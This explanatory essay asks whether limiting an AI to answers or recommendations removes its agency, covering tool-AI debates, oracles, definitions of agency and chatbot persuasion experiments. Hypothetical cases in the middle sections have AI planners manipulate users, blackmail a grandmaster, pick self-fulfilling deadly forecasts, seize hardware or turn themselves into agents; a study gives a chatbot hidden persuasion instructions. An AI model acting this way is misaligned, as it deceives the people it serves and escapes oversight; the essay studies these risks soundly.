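# Can restricting an AI system's outputs or architecture remove its agency?

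## What would it mean to remove an AI system's agency?

In AI research, agency is the degree to which a system selects its behaviour to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A pocket calculator has almost none. A program has a good deal if it books a trip, finds another connection when the airline cancels the first, and pays with its user's card. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to worry about systems that pursue goals competently: their behaviour can go badly wrong in conditions the designers did not anticipate, and very different goals tend to require the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

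Removing an AI system's agency could mean building a system that is capable without being an agent. Some proposals limit what the system can do. It might only answer questions, leave a human to carry out its plans, or run behind physical or software barriers that limit its effect on the outside world. Other proposals leave its outputs unrestricted and try to keep it from having goals, or limit how far ahead it can plan. Whether any of these measures removes agency depends partly on engineering and partly on what agency is, which philosophers and computer scientists disagree about.

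### From predicting text to taking actions

Most AI systems that people now call agents are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. To write an answer, the surrounding software picks a word or fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

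Developers first train the model on a huge amount of existing text. The model receives the opening of a sentence and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The model's outputs cannot change this text, because it existed before the model did. A model with only this training is a predictor, meaning it assigns probabilities to statements or continues text.

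In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure rates the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, give the example of AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its play improved as its developers took human input away. Developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning after the prediction stage, to make answers more helpful or to improve the model at long tasks. The consequences of the model's behaviour now shape the model, and training can give it a learned goal, meaning one that its designers did not specify.

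A language model only outputs text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, feeds back results and executes its outputs. If the model outputs a request for Thursday's cinema times, the scaffold runs the search, pastes the results into the model's input and calls the model again. Chai and Railton describe an agent of this sort that is asked for a film ticket. It checks schedules and reviews, considers the user's past preferences and buys the ticket. They write that a language model by itself has no inherent capacity to act except in response to prompts.

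The scaffold raises the system's autonomy, the extent to which it acts without a human deciding or approving each step. Autonomy is easy to confuse with agency, but a system can have one without much of the other. A washing machine runs its whole cycle without anyone's approval, though it hardly selects outcomes at all. A chess program that advises a human player has no autonomy in the game, because the human decides every move, but it still picks each suggestion for its tendency to win.

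### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Dividing agency this way makes it easier to see what a given restriction takes away. Fornasiere and Richardson's team works at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which hopes to build a highly intelligent system with few possible actions and no goals of its own.

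Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues start with a scale, which can only show a weight. A chess-playing robot can choose moves and shift the pieces. A language model with an internet connection can do far more, such as send emails, search databases and run code.

Goal-directedness is the disposition to favour behaviour that leads to preferred outcomes. A chess engine has it because it selects moves that lead to wins over moves that lead to losses. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, an ordinary classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, does not have it as long as its training score is the log likelihood. A classifier that puts double weight on one category, however, has a preference.

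Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a scan shows a tumour, and is scored by log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Among scans of a certain appearance, a share *q* show a tumour. If the classifier reports the probability *p* for these scans, its average score is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* equals *q*. With tumours in 20 per cent of such scans, the best report is 20 per cent. If every tumour counts twice, the average score becomes 2*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), the best report rises to 2*q*/(1 + *q*), and the classifier gives 33 per cent for the same scans.

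This is arguably not a preference, because the definition is about preferring one outcome in the environment to another, and a tilt towards reporting tumours doesn't cause any tumours. But the tilt does come from somebody's choice of weights, which nothing in the scans required. Log likelihood leaves no such choice open, since the observations alone determine the best answer.

A language model that has learned only to match the distribution of human text lacks agency, like the ordinary classifier. Fornasiere and colleagues add that it can easily gain agency through a scaffold, reinforcement learning, or instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. A prompt that sets up a goal is often enough, because the training text was written by people, who pursue goals, and a model that continues their writing faithfully will also pursue goals.

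LawZero uses "intelligence" to cover learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. Planning means searching over sequences of actions by predicting their consequences, so it uses intelligence to make the predictions and goal-directedness to rank the sequences. Chai and Railton give a more detailed list of seven capacities, each also a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva scores low on this list. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on the reef, which distinguishes it from a grain of sand that the current happens to carry along the same path.

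### Four places for a restriction

A designer who wants to reduce an AI system's agency can change its output channel, who or what carries out its outputs, its training signal, or its internal search for plans. An imaginary route planner for a delivery firm can illustrate all four. It receives the map, live traffic data and the day's parcel list. It searches through thousands of sequences of turns, predicts how long each would take, and sends the best ones straight to a fleet of driverless vans. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding early deliveries.

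The firm could narrow the planner's output channel by disconnecting the vans, so that it could only answer questions, such as how many minutes it takes to drive from the depot to the hospital. A system restricted in this way is called an oracle. The planner's affordances would shrink almost to those of the scale, but its internals would be unchanged, so it would still run the search and rank routes by how early the parcels arrive.

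The firm could instead hire drivers and have the planner display its best route, leaving a person to decide whether to take it, as the 2012 tool AI proposal recommended. This reduces the planner's autonomy as long as the drivers really do decide, but it may not reduce its agency. Chai and Railton discuss smart glasses that give the wearer instructions for a task and adjust each one to what the wearer has just done. They class the software as an agent that acts on its surroundings indirectly, through a human.

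Changing the training signal is a deeper change because it affects what the planner learns to do. Rewarding early deliveries reinforces whatever makes deliveries early. If the firm also runs a navigation app for ordinary motorists, this can include sending them down other roads. Training would make routes that empty the ring road more common because they score well, even if no designer intended it. The developers could instead train the planner to predict journey times from a fixed archive of past trips. Its outputs can't alter the archive, so it would not be rewarded for emptying the ring road.

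The remaining option is to limit the search. A planner that looks only one junction ahead cannot plan how to clear the ring road, but it also cannot find a detour whose benefit comes twenty minutes later, and it will send vans into more dead ends.

The output channel and the driver determine what the planner can do on the road. The training signal affects what it is disposed to pursue, and the limit on search affects how well it can pursue distant goals. None of the four constrains the firm, whose management can next year reconnect the vans, retrain the model, or write a scaffold that calls the one-junction planner ten thousand times and does the searching outside it.

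### The planner with a cut cable

Definitions of agency that lead to the same conclusions about most everyday machines lead to different conclusions about an extreme version of the first restriction. In this version, the original planner keeps its full search and the preference for early deliveries that it learned in training, but the only cable carrying its output is cut. It still receives traffic data and chooses a route for each van every few seconds, but the routes never leave the machine. Did cutting the cable remove the planner's agency, or only prevent the planner from exercising it?

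By LawZero's account, removing a system's affordances removes its agency, or very nearly. Fornasiere and colleagues call an entity agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of their components: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. A system with no affordances "cannot affect the world", however intelligent and goal-directed it may be. They give no formula for combining the scores, but "high on all three" suggests that a system scoring zero on one component has little or no agency. Agency then depends on the machine's wiring as well as the machine itself, so someone could quickly remove or restore it by changing the wiring.

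Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, also make agency depend on the channel, but they set a much lower bar for agency. They grant that high cognitive ability could in theory exist without agency, but point out that a question-answering machine in contact with a persistent world is already an agent. Its actions are pieces of text, and it differs from a robot in having less control and a narrower channel. By this standard, the planner that only displayed minutes to the hospital was still an agent, since displaying a number is an action. Only cutting off all its output would leave it with no actions, and the firm could not use a planner whose answers nobody can read.

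The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Chai and Railton make nearly the same distinction for machines, treating agency as a kind of process and an agent as a system whose internal architecture is capable of it. On this usage, the disconnected planner is still an agent but has stopped exercising agency. It keeps most of Chai and Railton's seven capacities, since it still represents the roads, assigns values to routes and selects among them. But it can no longer initiate what it selects or learn from the outcomes of its own behaviour. On their account, the loss of learning would grow over time, because learning through action is a main source of intelligence.

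It is unclear, though, whether cutting the planner's cable is like locking the prisoner's door. According to the standard theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions *would* cause the right events in the right way. The planner's internal states would still produce a signal at the cut end of the cable, but they would not move a van. A locked door removes the opportunity to walk but not the ability, whereas a severed nerve removes the ability. The theory does not settle which of these the cut cable is more like.

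Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. On his approach, ascribing beliefs and desires to the system is appropriate where these predictions succeed. After the cut, an observer who watches only the vans has nothing left to predict, but one who clips a probe to the cut end can still forecast the next route quite well by assuming that the planner "wants" early deliveries and "believes" the bridge is jammed. So the planner keeps its agency if signals inside the machine room count as behaviour, and I see no good reason in Dennett's test not to count them.

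Later writers put different weight on that kind of success. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals, but leaves open whether they have any. Most defenders of the standard theory require more than successful prediction. They hold that the system must contain the right internal states with the right content, and cutting a cable doesn't change those states.

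Kenton and colleagues make Dennett's idea testable in principle. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. In their worked example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that finds this out and switches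 to the left has adapted its policy.

To check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about, the experimenter in the formal test also removes the link between the mouse's choice and its position, then moves the cheese again. Both choices now yield cheese equally often, so the mouse's rule should stop responding to where the cheese is. The mouse makes a genuine decision if its rule responds to the cheese's location only when the link is present.

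Whether the planner still passes the test after the cut depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. If the diagram includes a link between routes and vans, and the cut is one possible setting of that link, the experimenter can restore it, close a bridge and watch the routes change. The planner then passes the test, and the cut has only prevented it from exercising its agency. If the diagram has no link to restore, closing a bridge never makes one route better than another for the parcels, so the test finds neither a decision nor an agent. The proof in *Discovering Agents* assumes that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its direct causes. This favours restoring the link, but only if the modeller drew one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a closely related objection: *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a "mechanism",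 and its algorithm finds an agent in a causal model that includes such variables but none in essentially the same model without them.

Kenton and colleagues' definition can also deny agency to a planner whose cable is intact. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A planner that replays fixed rules from training would fail this test on its own, while one that searches an updated map afresh has a better claim to pass. In the LessWrong discussion *discovering agents*, a member of the team suggested the name "proper agents" for systems that are agentic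 in themselves rather than inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training, but admitted that the idea was still half-developed.

If *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) is right, AI systems have no agency to remove. On its humanist view, an agent thinks ahead, acts on intentions, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself. The essay says machines currently can do none of this, so AI is a tool and should stay under human control. It offers more assertion than argument that machines lack these abilities, and other definitions of an agent are less demanding. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), for instance, does not require an agent to have human-like mental states. The choice of definition doesn't change the outcome when a van follows a bad route into a river, but Margaryan's does keep attention on the people who design and control the machine.

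Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, share that concern about accountability, but they reject the idea that a machine has more or less agency. They argue that people attribute agency to one another and to things in particular social settings, and that the attribution can vary with the observer. On this view, the cut would matter only if it changed whether the dispatchers treat the silent planner as something that makes decisions and can take the blame for them. This is a fair description of how people use the word "agency", but it gives an engineer no way to predict what the planner will do.

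A forecast of what the disconnected planner would do matters most when someone repairs its cable. A second disconnected machine could have learned only to predict journey times from old records. While disconnected, neither machine has any affordances, and nobody outside the room could tell them apart. Once both are reconnected, the planner sends out routes it has selected for early delivery, including any that empty the ring road, while the other machine outputs journey times in minutes.

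## Is an AI that only recommends actions different from one that takes them?

When the delivery firm repairs its planner's cable, it could connect the planner to a screen instead of to the vans. The planner would still search for early deliveries, but a dispatcher would read the best route and decide whether anyone should drive it. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work, to take this form. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make powerful AI safe by giving it the right goals, and he thought it had overlooked a simpler option. Much of the debate took place on the forum LessWrong, where readers discussed his argument under the title *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

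### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's example of an AI that only recommends actions was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. A route's score doesn't depend on whether the user accepts it, so the program has no incentive to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate, from a data set *D*, which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool, or a tool into an agent, by replacing the second step. Karnofsky thought the steps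 were separable in nearly all existing software. For example, IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

On this account, it is a category error to say that a tool wants anything. The first step finds a maximum and the second displays it, and neither includes an instruction to achieve it. Karnofsky contrasted tools with the oracles that the institute had discussed, which he read as agents locked in a box, or as agents carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool would not need to be contained, because it would have no motives. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately.

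Karnofsky also anticipated some objections. Many people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and expected that program to become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and stop, leaving a better tool. Others pointed out that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and print a recommendation to collect more, with its reasons. Some worried that rival teams would build agents to get ahead. He thought the remedy was security against reckless people, since anyone willing to release an untested agent would ignore safety theory too.

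### The program, line by line

Karnofsky had already sketched the program in code. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call and the follow-up emails, in which Karnofsky tried out the idea on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more.

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. For the delivery firm, it might turn "early parcels, but don't waste fuel" into a score for each way the day could turn out. Karnofsky assumed that this step would interpret a request about as well as a person does.

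The second line starts a loop over every action on a fixed list. The program passes each action, along with a fixed data set too large for any human to process, to a prediction function that returns the expected outcome. Karnofsky pictured this function as the human method of prediction running on much better hardware. He thought it was the only part of the program that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

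The next line scores the predicted outcome with the utility function. If the score is higher than the best so far, the program replaces the stored score and action with the new ones. After the loop, the last line reports the highest-scoring action through an interface like Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions.

The program finds the action *a* for which *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) is highest, where *f* is the prediction function and *U* the utility function. To turn the tool into an agent, a programmer only has to change "report" to "execute" in the last line. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because it meant that programmers could leave the execution out. Tallinn disagreed, saying it would be trivial to add a "master" program that used the predictor to pursue a goal. He imagined one that repeatedly queried the predictor about which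 data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work.

Tallinn also worried about the prediction function, which he called a rug with every potential problem swept under it. He asked what the system would do with a very hard question, and what would stop it from taking over more hardware to work out the answer. Karnofsky replied that people can estimate an action's consequences without performing it, and that a function that turns data into predictions has no means of interfering with the world. That seems right for the program he wrote, since none of its code acquires anything. It is less reassuring for a system that learns its own way of predicting, because people didn't write its code for predicting and can't simply read it.

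A reader of Karnofsky's objection pointed out that the prediction function is also ambiguous. It could predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program outputs it. Suppose the planner considers recommending that the firm close a depot. On the second reading, the prediction includes drivers resigning because they heard about the recommendation, before the firm has decided whether to follow it. The program then ranks its recommendations partly by how people will react to them, which is what Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

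He told Tallinn that such a tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about a runaway program, but he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

### What the program leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) replied for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was an obvious one or that it would make the hard work unnecessary. He counted four "magical" components in the program, meaning parts whose workings nobody had specified: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the method of search and the explanation to the user. An agent needs most of the same parts, so he expected a safe tool to need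 much the same expertise.

The search is a problem because no program can try every action. A route planner, for example, may use A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, guided by an estimate of the distance remaining. A faster version, weighted A*, only guarantees a route within a known factor of the best. Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. It is easy to work out where a given sequence of turns will leave the cube, but researchers took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

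A planner that searches over actions in the real world will fall much further short of the best answer. Its recommendations therefore depend on both its goal and which plans its algorithm finds easily. Two planners with the same goal and the same data could send the vans different ways. In Karnofsky's loop, a user could check nearly everything that mattered by checking the utility function and the predictions. When the search is limited, the user also has to ask why the program found this plan and missed the others.

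The explanation is harder still. The full explanation of why a chess computer such as Deep Blue moved a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, people may have no way to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, users will ask for plans they can understand. The tool then needs some way to choose between explanations. Yudkowsky described this more formally as modeling the user and the universe, predicting how closely the user's beliefs would match the universe after each possible explanation, and selecting an explanation on that basis. The second step of Karnofsky's program therefore includes its own search over things to tell a person.

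Yudkowsky illustrated how this could go wrong with an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool outputs a forecast, labelled 99.999 per cent reliable, that the patient's death is imminent and unavoidable. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

A made-up example shows how different ways of scoring an explanation fail. Suppose a drug saves 55 per cent of patients who are told the true odds, and 60 per cent of those who feel certain of a cure, because more of them finish the treatment. The tool can display one of three messages. Its accuracy score is again the log likelihood, where zero is perfect.

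| Message | Average accuracy score | Patients who survive |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a 55 per cent chance with this drug" | −0.69 | 55% |
| "You will die soon, whatever you do" (99.999 per cent certain) | −0.00001 | 0% |
| "This drug will cure you" (99.9 per cent certain) | −2.76 | 60% |

A tool that selects for accuracy displays the second message, because the patient's reaction makes the forecast come true, and one that selects for survival displays the third, which is false. Neither tool displays the honest message. Yudkowsky added that selecting for the patient's happiness would favor messages that persuade people to take drugs.

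Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. His program would calculate an approximation of AIXI's best policy. One fixed routine, not driven by a utility function, would print the policy, and another would answer questions about its effects. People would inspect the policy, adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. A fixed routine doesn't choose among the three messages in the table, so it can't pick one for its effect on the patient.

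Yudkowsky saw two difficulties. AIXI predicts its inputs by combining a vast range of programs, and nobody knows what the inner workings of those programs represent. A goal for AIXI can therefore refer only to the data it receives, and nobody knew how to make it refer to things in the world such as patients or vans. He also doubted that a fixed routine could explain a superhuman planning method to people unless it considered which statements would help them understand the method and which would make them misunderstand it.

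This leaves Karnofsky with a choice between explanations that people can't follow and explanations selected for their effect on people. Language models have arguably made that choice less stark since 2012, because a model trained to predict human writing can produce a readable explanation without scoring its effect on anyone. But that training doesn't tie the explanation to the search that produced the plan, so the user may get a clear explanation that doesn't give the actual reasons for the plan.

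### Is the plan itself the danger?

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in written conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that began in September 2021. He argued that the danger comes from a powerful search for plans that work, no matter who carries them out. If a system designs DNA sequences for building tiny machines, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends them straight to a laboratory or a person copies them into an email.

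*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Arnold, 2022) explains the reasoning through a lightly fictionalised dialogue between Arnold and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. It starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Almost all of them fail. Most of those that work involve acquiring resources and using systems that pursue goals, because these help with almost any difficult task. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because "get more resources" takes far less information to specify than what humans value. So far the argument involves only a list of plans and no agent, but an honest oracle asked for a plan will return one from near the top of that list.

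Having a careful researcher read each plan and throw out the harmful ones might not be enough, according to Arnold's dialogue. The researcher may not be able to recognise a harmful plan, and may have to read a huge number of plans before reaching a good one.

How much the second reason matters depends on how the search works. One participant in the discussion pointed out that rare plans are not necessarily hard to find, since each yes-or-no test can halve the number of candidates. Finding one good plan in a hundred takes about 7 halvings, and finding one in a hundred million takes about 27. Another replied that a human judge who spends ten hours on each plan would need more than 100,000 years to review a hundred million. The first answered that judges can compare plans and move the search towards the better ones, much as researchers have trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking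 people which of two attempts looked closer. This works when partial success is visible, but a plan that deceives its judges slightly better than the last one would also win the comparison.

A commenter on Arnold's dialogue added that very ambitious plans can't be complete in advance. Even in chess, a list of replies to every possible move would be far too long. A plan for a biology project would have to specify what to do after every possible experimental result, including results that force scientists to rethink their theories. The way to shorten such a plan is to include something that reasons as it goes. The commenter concluded that an oracle given a big enough problem can do only four things: find no plan, run out of time or memory, propose running a reasoning system, or ask for a constant stream of observations and recommend one opaque action at a time. The first two are useless, the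 third moves the safety problem to the new reasoning system, and the fourth makes the oracle effectively an agent.

The commenter thought curing cancer might be easy enough that this argument doesn't apply. The third case also has a gap, because the reasoning system could be a laboratory full of people. An oracle that suggests which experiments those people should run next contributes less than one that cures cancer by itself, but it leaves them to interpret the results.

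Ngo replied to Arnold by replacing curing cancer in the argument with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, where programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis and granted that it may hold for taking over the galaxy. Deciding whether it holds for curing cancer therefore requires something beyond the argument's structure.

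Several people answered that chess is safe because the program's search covers only chess moves. One thought a safe system could probably handle the Riemann hypothesis as well, since the problem is hard but isolated from the real world. Another imagined a general chess oracle that also knows about the world outside the board. It recommends that the player ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair, and loses on purpose. If the search covers people as well as chess moves, this may be a more reliable way to win than playing good chess.

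This explains well why chess programs are harmless, but it doesn't quite answer Ngo. He agreed that a highly agentic AI would do undesirable things with almost any task, but he was asking how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be. Evolution shaped humans to pursue power much more than to do abstract science, so he expected machines to overtake people at science while remaining worse at taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought these abilities would develop together, just as a system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to driving blue ones, even without training on them.

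Ngo also asked about a planner that works only on imaginary situations. Yudkowsky granted that it would be noticeably less dangerous, but pointed out that a user could describe the real world to it as an imaginary situation. The planner would then be as dangerous as any other, with no change to its internals. Even if training could make a planner spend 99 per cent of its effort on the task and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, Yudkowsky thought that 1 per cent would be lethal in a system able to design molecular machines. He also doubted that the system would separate the two, since it would treat both as steps toward the outcome.

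That November, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that plans with a big impact require this kind of reasoning and that developers will build systems that do it. But he thought it still helps to have a human between the plan and the action. A displayed plan can cause human extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads, while an agent could cause the same disaster with a much simpler plan. Displaying plans therefore raises the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes deadly. Shah thought there was a fair chance that it raises that level enough for people to get the help they need from AI before reaching it. He also thought that a search is frightening only if it is aimed at a bad goal, and that developers might aim it well enough without much effort.

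Yudkowsky replied that checking an AI's plans helps only when the plans are too weak to matter. He thought that a plan strong enough to save the world would contain things nobody can check, such as megabytes of instructions for placing individual atoms, while an AI whose plans were too weak to have large consequences would be practically useless. But some plans between these extremes are hard to find and easy to check. A dispatcher can't search thousands of routes, but can see within a minute that one of them goes through a school playground. A computer can check every step of a proof that no human could have found. Shah's argument is convincing for tasks like these, provided that people check before they act. It is much weaker for a DNA sequence, whose effects are hard to check.

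### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) suggests that a tool that only recommends actions might recommend turning itself into an agent. He imagines a tool that looks for the best plan within its controller's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might copy the tool's software into another machine as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations.

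Karnofsky's program can produce this result without any motive. If its list of actions includes "let this program drive the vans", and the prediction function calculates that parcels would arrive earlier that way, the action gets the highest score and the program displays it. The firm can delete that entry, but it can't easily delete every complicated plan that has the same effect.

Armstrong also describes the tool as motivated to get itself turned into an agent, but this doesn't follow. A program can rank a plan first without doing anything to get people to adopt it. The tool would push its users towards the plan only if something selected its explanations for their effect on what users do, as in the example of the patient.

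One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not set up an agent that carries on, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't rule out a plan that turns the tool into an agent. A program that halts after a second can still output instructions for a machine that runs for years. But he admitted that his claim was certain only for a toy case, and that working out how far it applies to realistic systems would be a much longer project.

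### Acting on an oracle's answers

In 2025 the same dispute arose again over a system designed to have no goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it the result of each action.

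A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the paper still distinguished too sharply between systems that are goal-directed, such as a chess program, and systems that are not, such as an ordinary classifier. The critic argued that a programmer could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess player as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves".

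Another participant replied that the difference is one of degree and depends on how developers train the system. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, if those outcomes take a long time to arrive, if the system alternates rapidly between acting and observing, and if its outputs work through much of the outside world to produce the outcomes. The extremes would be a system that acts many times a second for years and learns from a company's share price, and one that learns only from scores on its outputs, regardless of their effects. The chess classifier could fall near either extreme, depending on the source of its quality labels. If a human expert supplied them, the classifier's own play would not have affected its training, but if they were based on its own wins and losses, it would be much more like AlphaZero.

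The critic accepted that the scale was real and that the paper's proposals would probably move systems away from agency. But one complication raised in the thread was that systems at the safer end might be less capable for the same computing power. Developers who need a certain level of ability would then use more computing power to reach it, which might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the thread could say how large this effect would be.

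The discussion then turned to a blunter claim, that an oracle is just as much of an agent as any other system unless people ignore its answers altogether. The participant who had described the scale thought this was clearly false. What makes powerful agents worrying is that their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them, so the outputs have to change with what people are going to do. An oracle's answers depend on a criterion such as truth, which stays the same whatever anyone does next. (The participant set aside predictions that bring about their own truth.)

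Suppose the delivery firm's dispatcher refuses every route that uses the tunnel. A planner that selects its messages for early deliveries would do better by describing the tunnel route as something else. An oracle that selects them for truth would call it the tunnel route, even though the dispatcher would then reject it.

But another participant pointed out that many people want to use an oracle very directly, by asking it which code to put into a robot and then installing that code. Could an oracle trained only for truth still steer the world if people used it this way?

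A truthful oracle could still recommend the plan that Karnofsky's loop would have picked, because that plan is the true answer to "which code would finish this job fastest?" The oracle is less of an agent than the planner, since it doesn't adapt its answers to get the job done, but the oracle and an obedient user together do everything an agent does. The oracle's truthfulness helps only if the user also asks what else the code would do and is willing to leave the robot switched off.

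## How far does limiting a system to text or checkable answers limit its effects?

An oracle's effects depend on how readily people act on its answers. Researchers have begun to measure this with chatbots, which have the least restricted output of the systems limited to text or checkable answers. A chatbot without a scaffold can only display text, but that text can be almost anything.

### Persuasion and advice

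Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards that position in the average condition. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they had disagreed at first. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

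Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour because people can change their opinions without acting on them. They had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, so experiments on opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do. However, signing a petition is a small step, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

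In these experiments the researchers paid people to have a conversation on the chosen subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided them into groups for another eight. In one group the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden instructions would have shifted the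 vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

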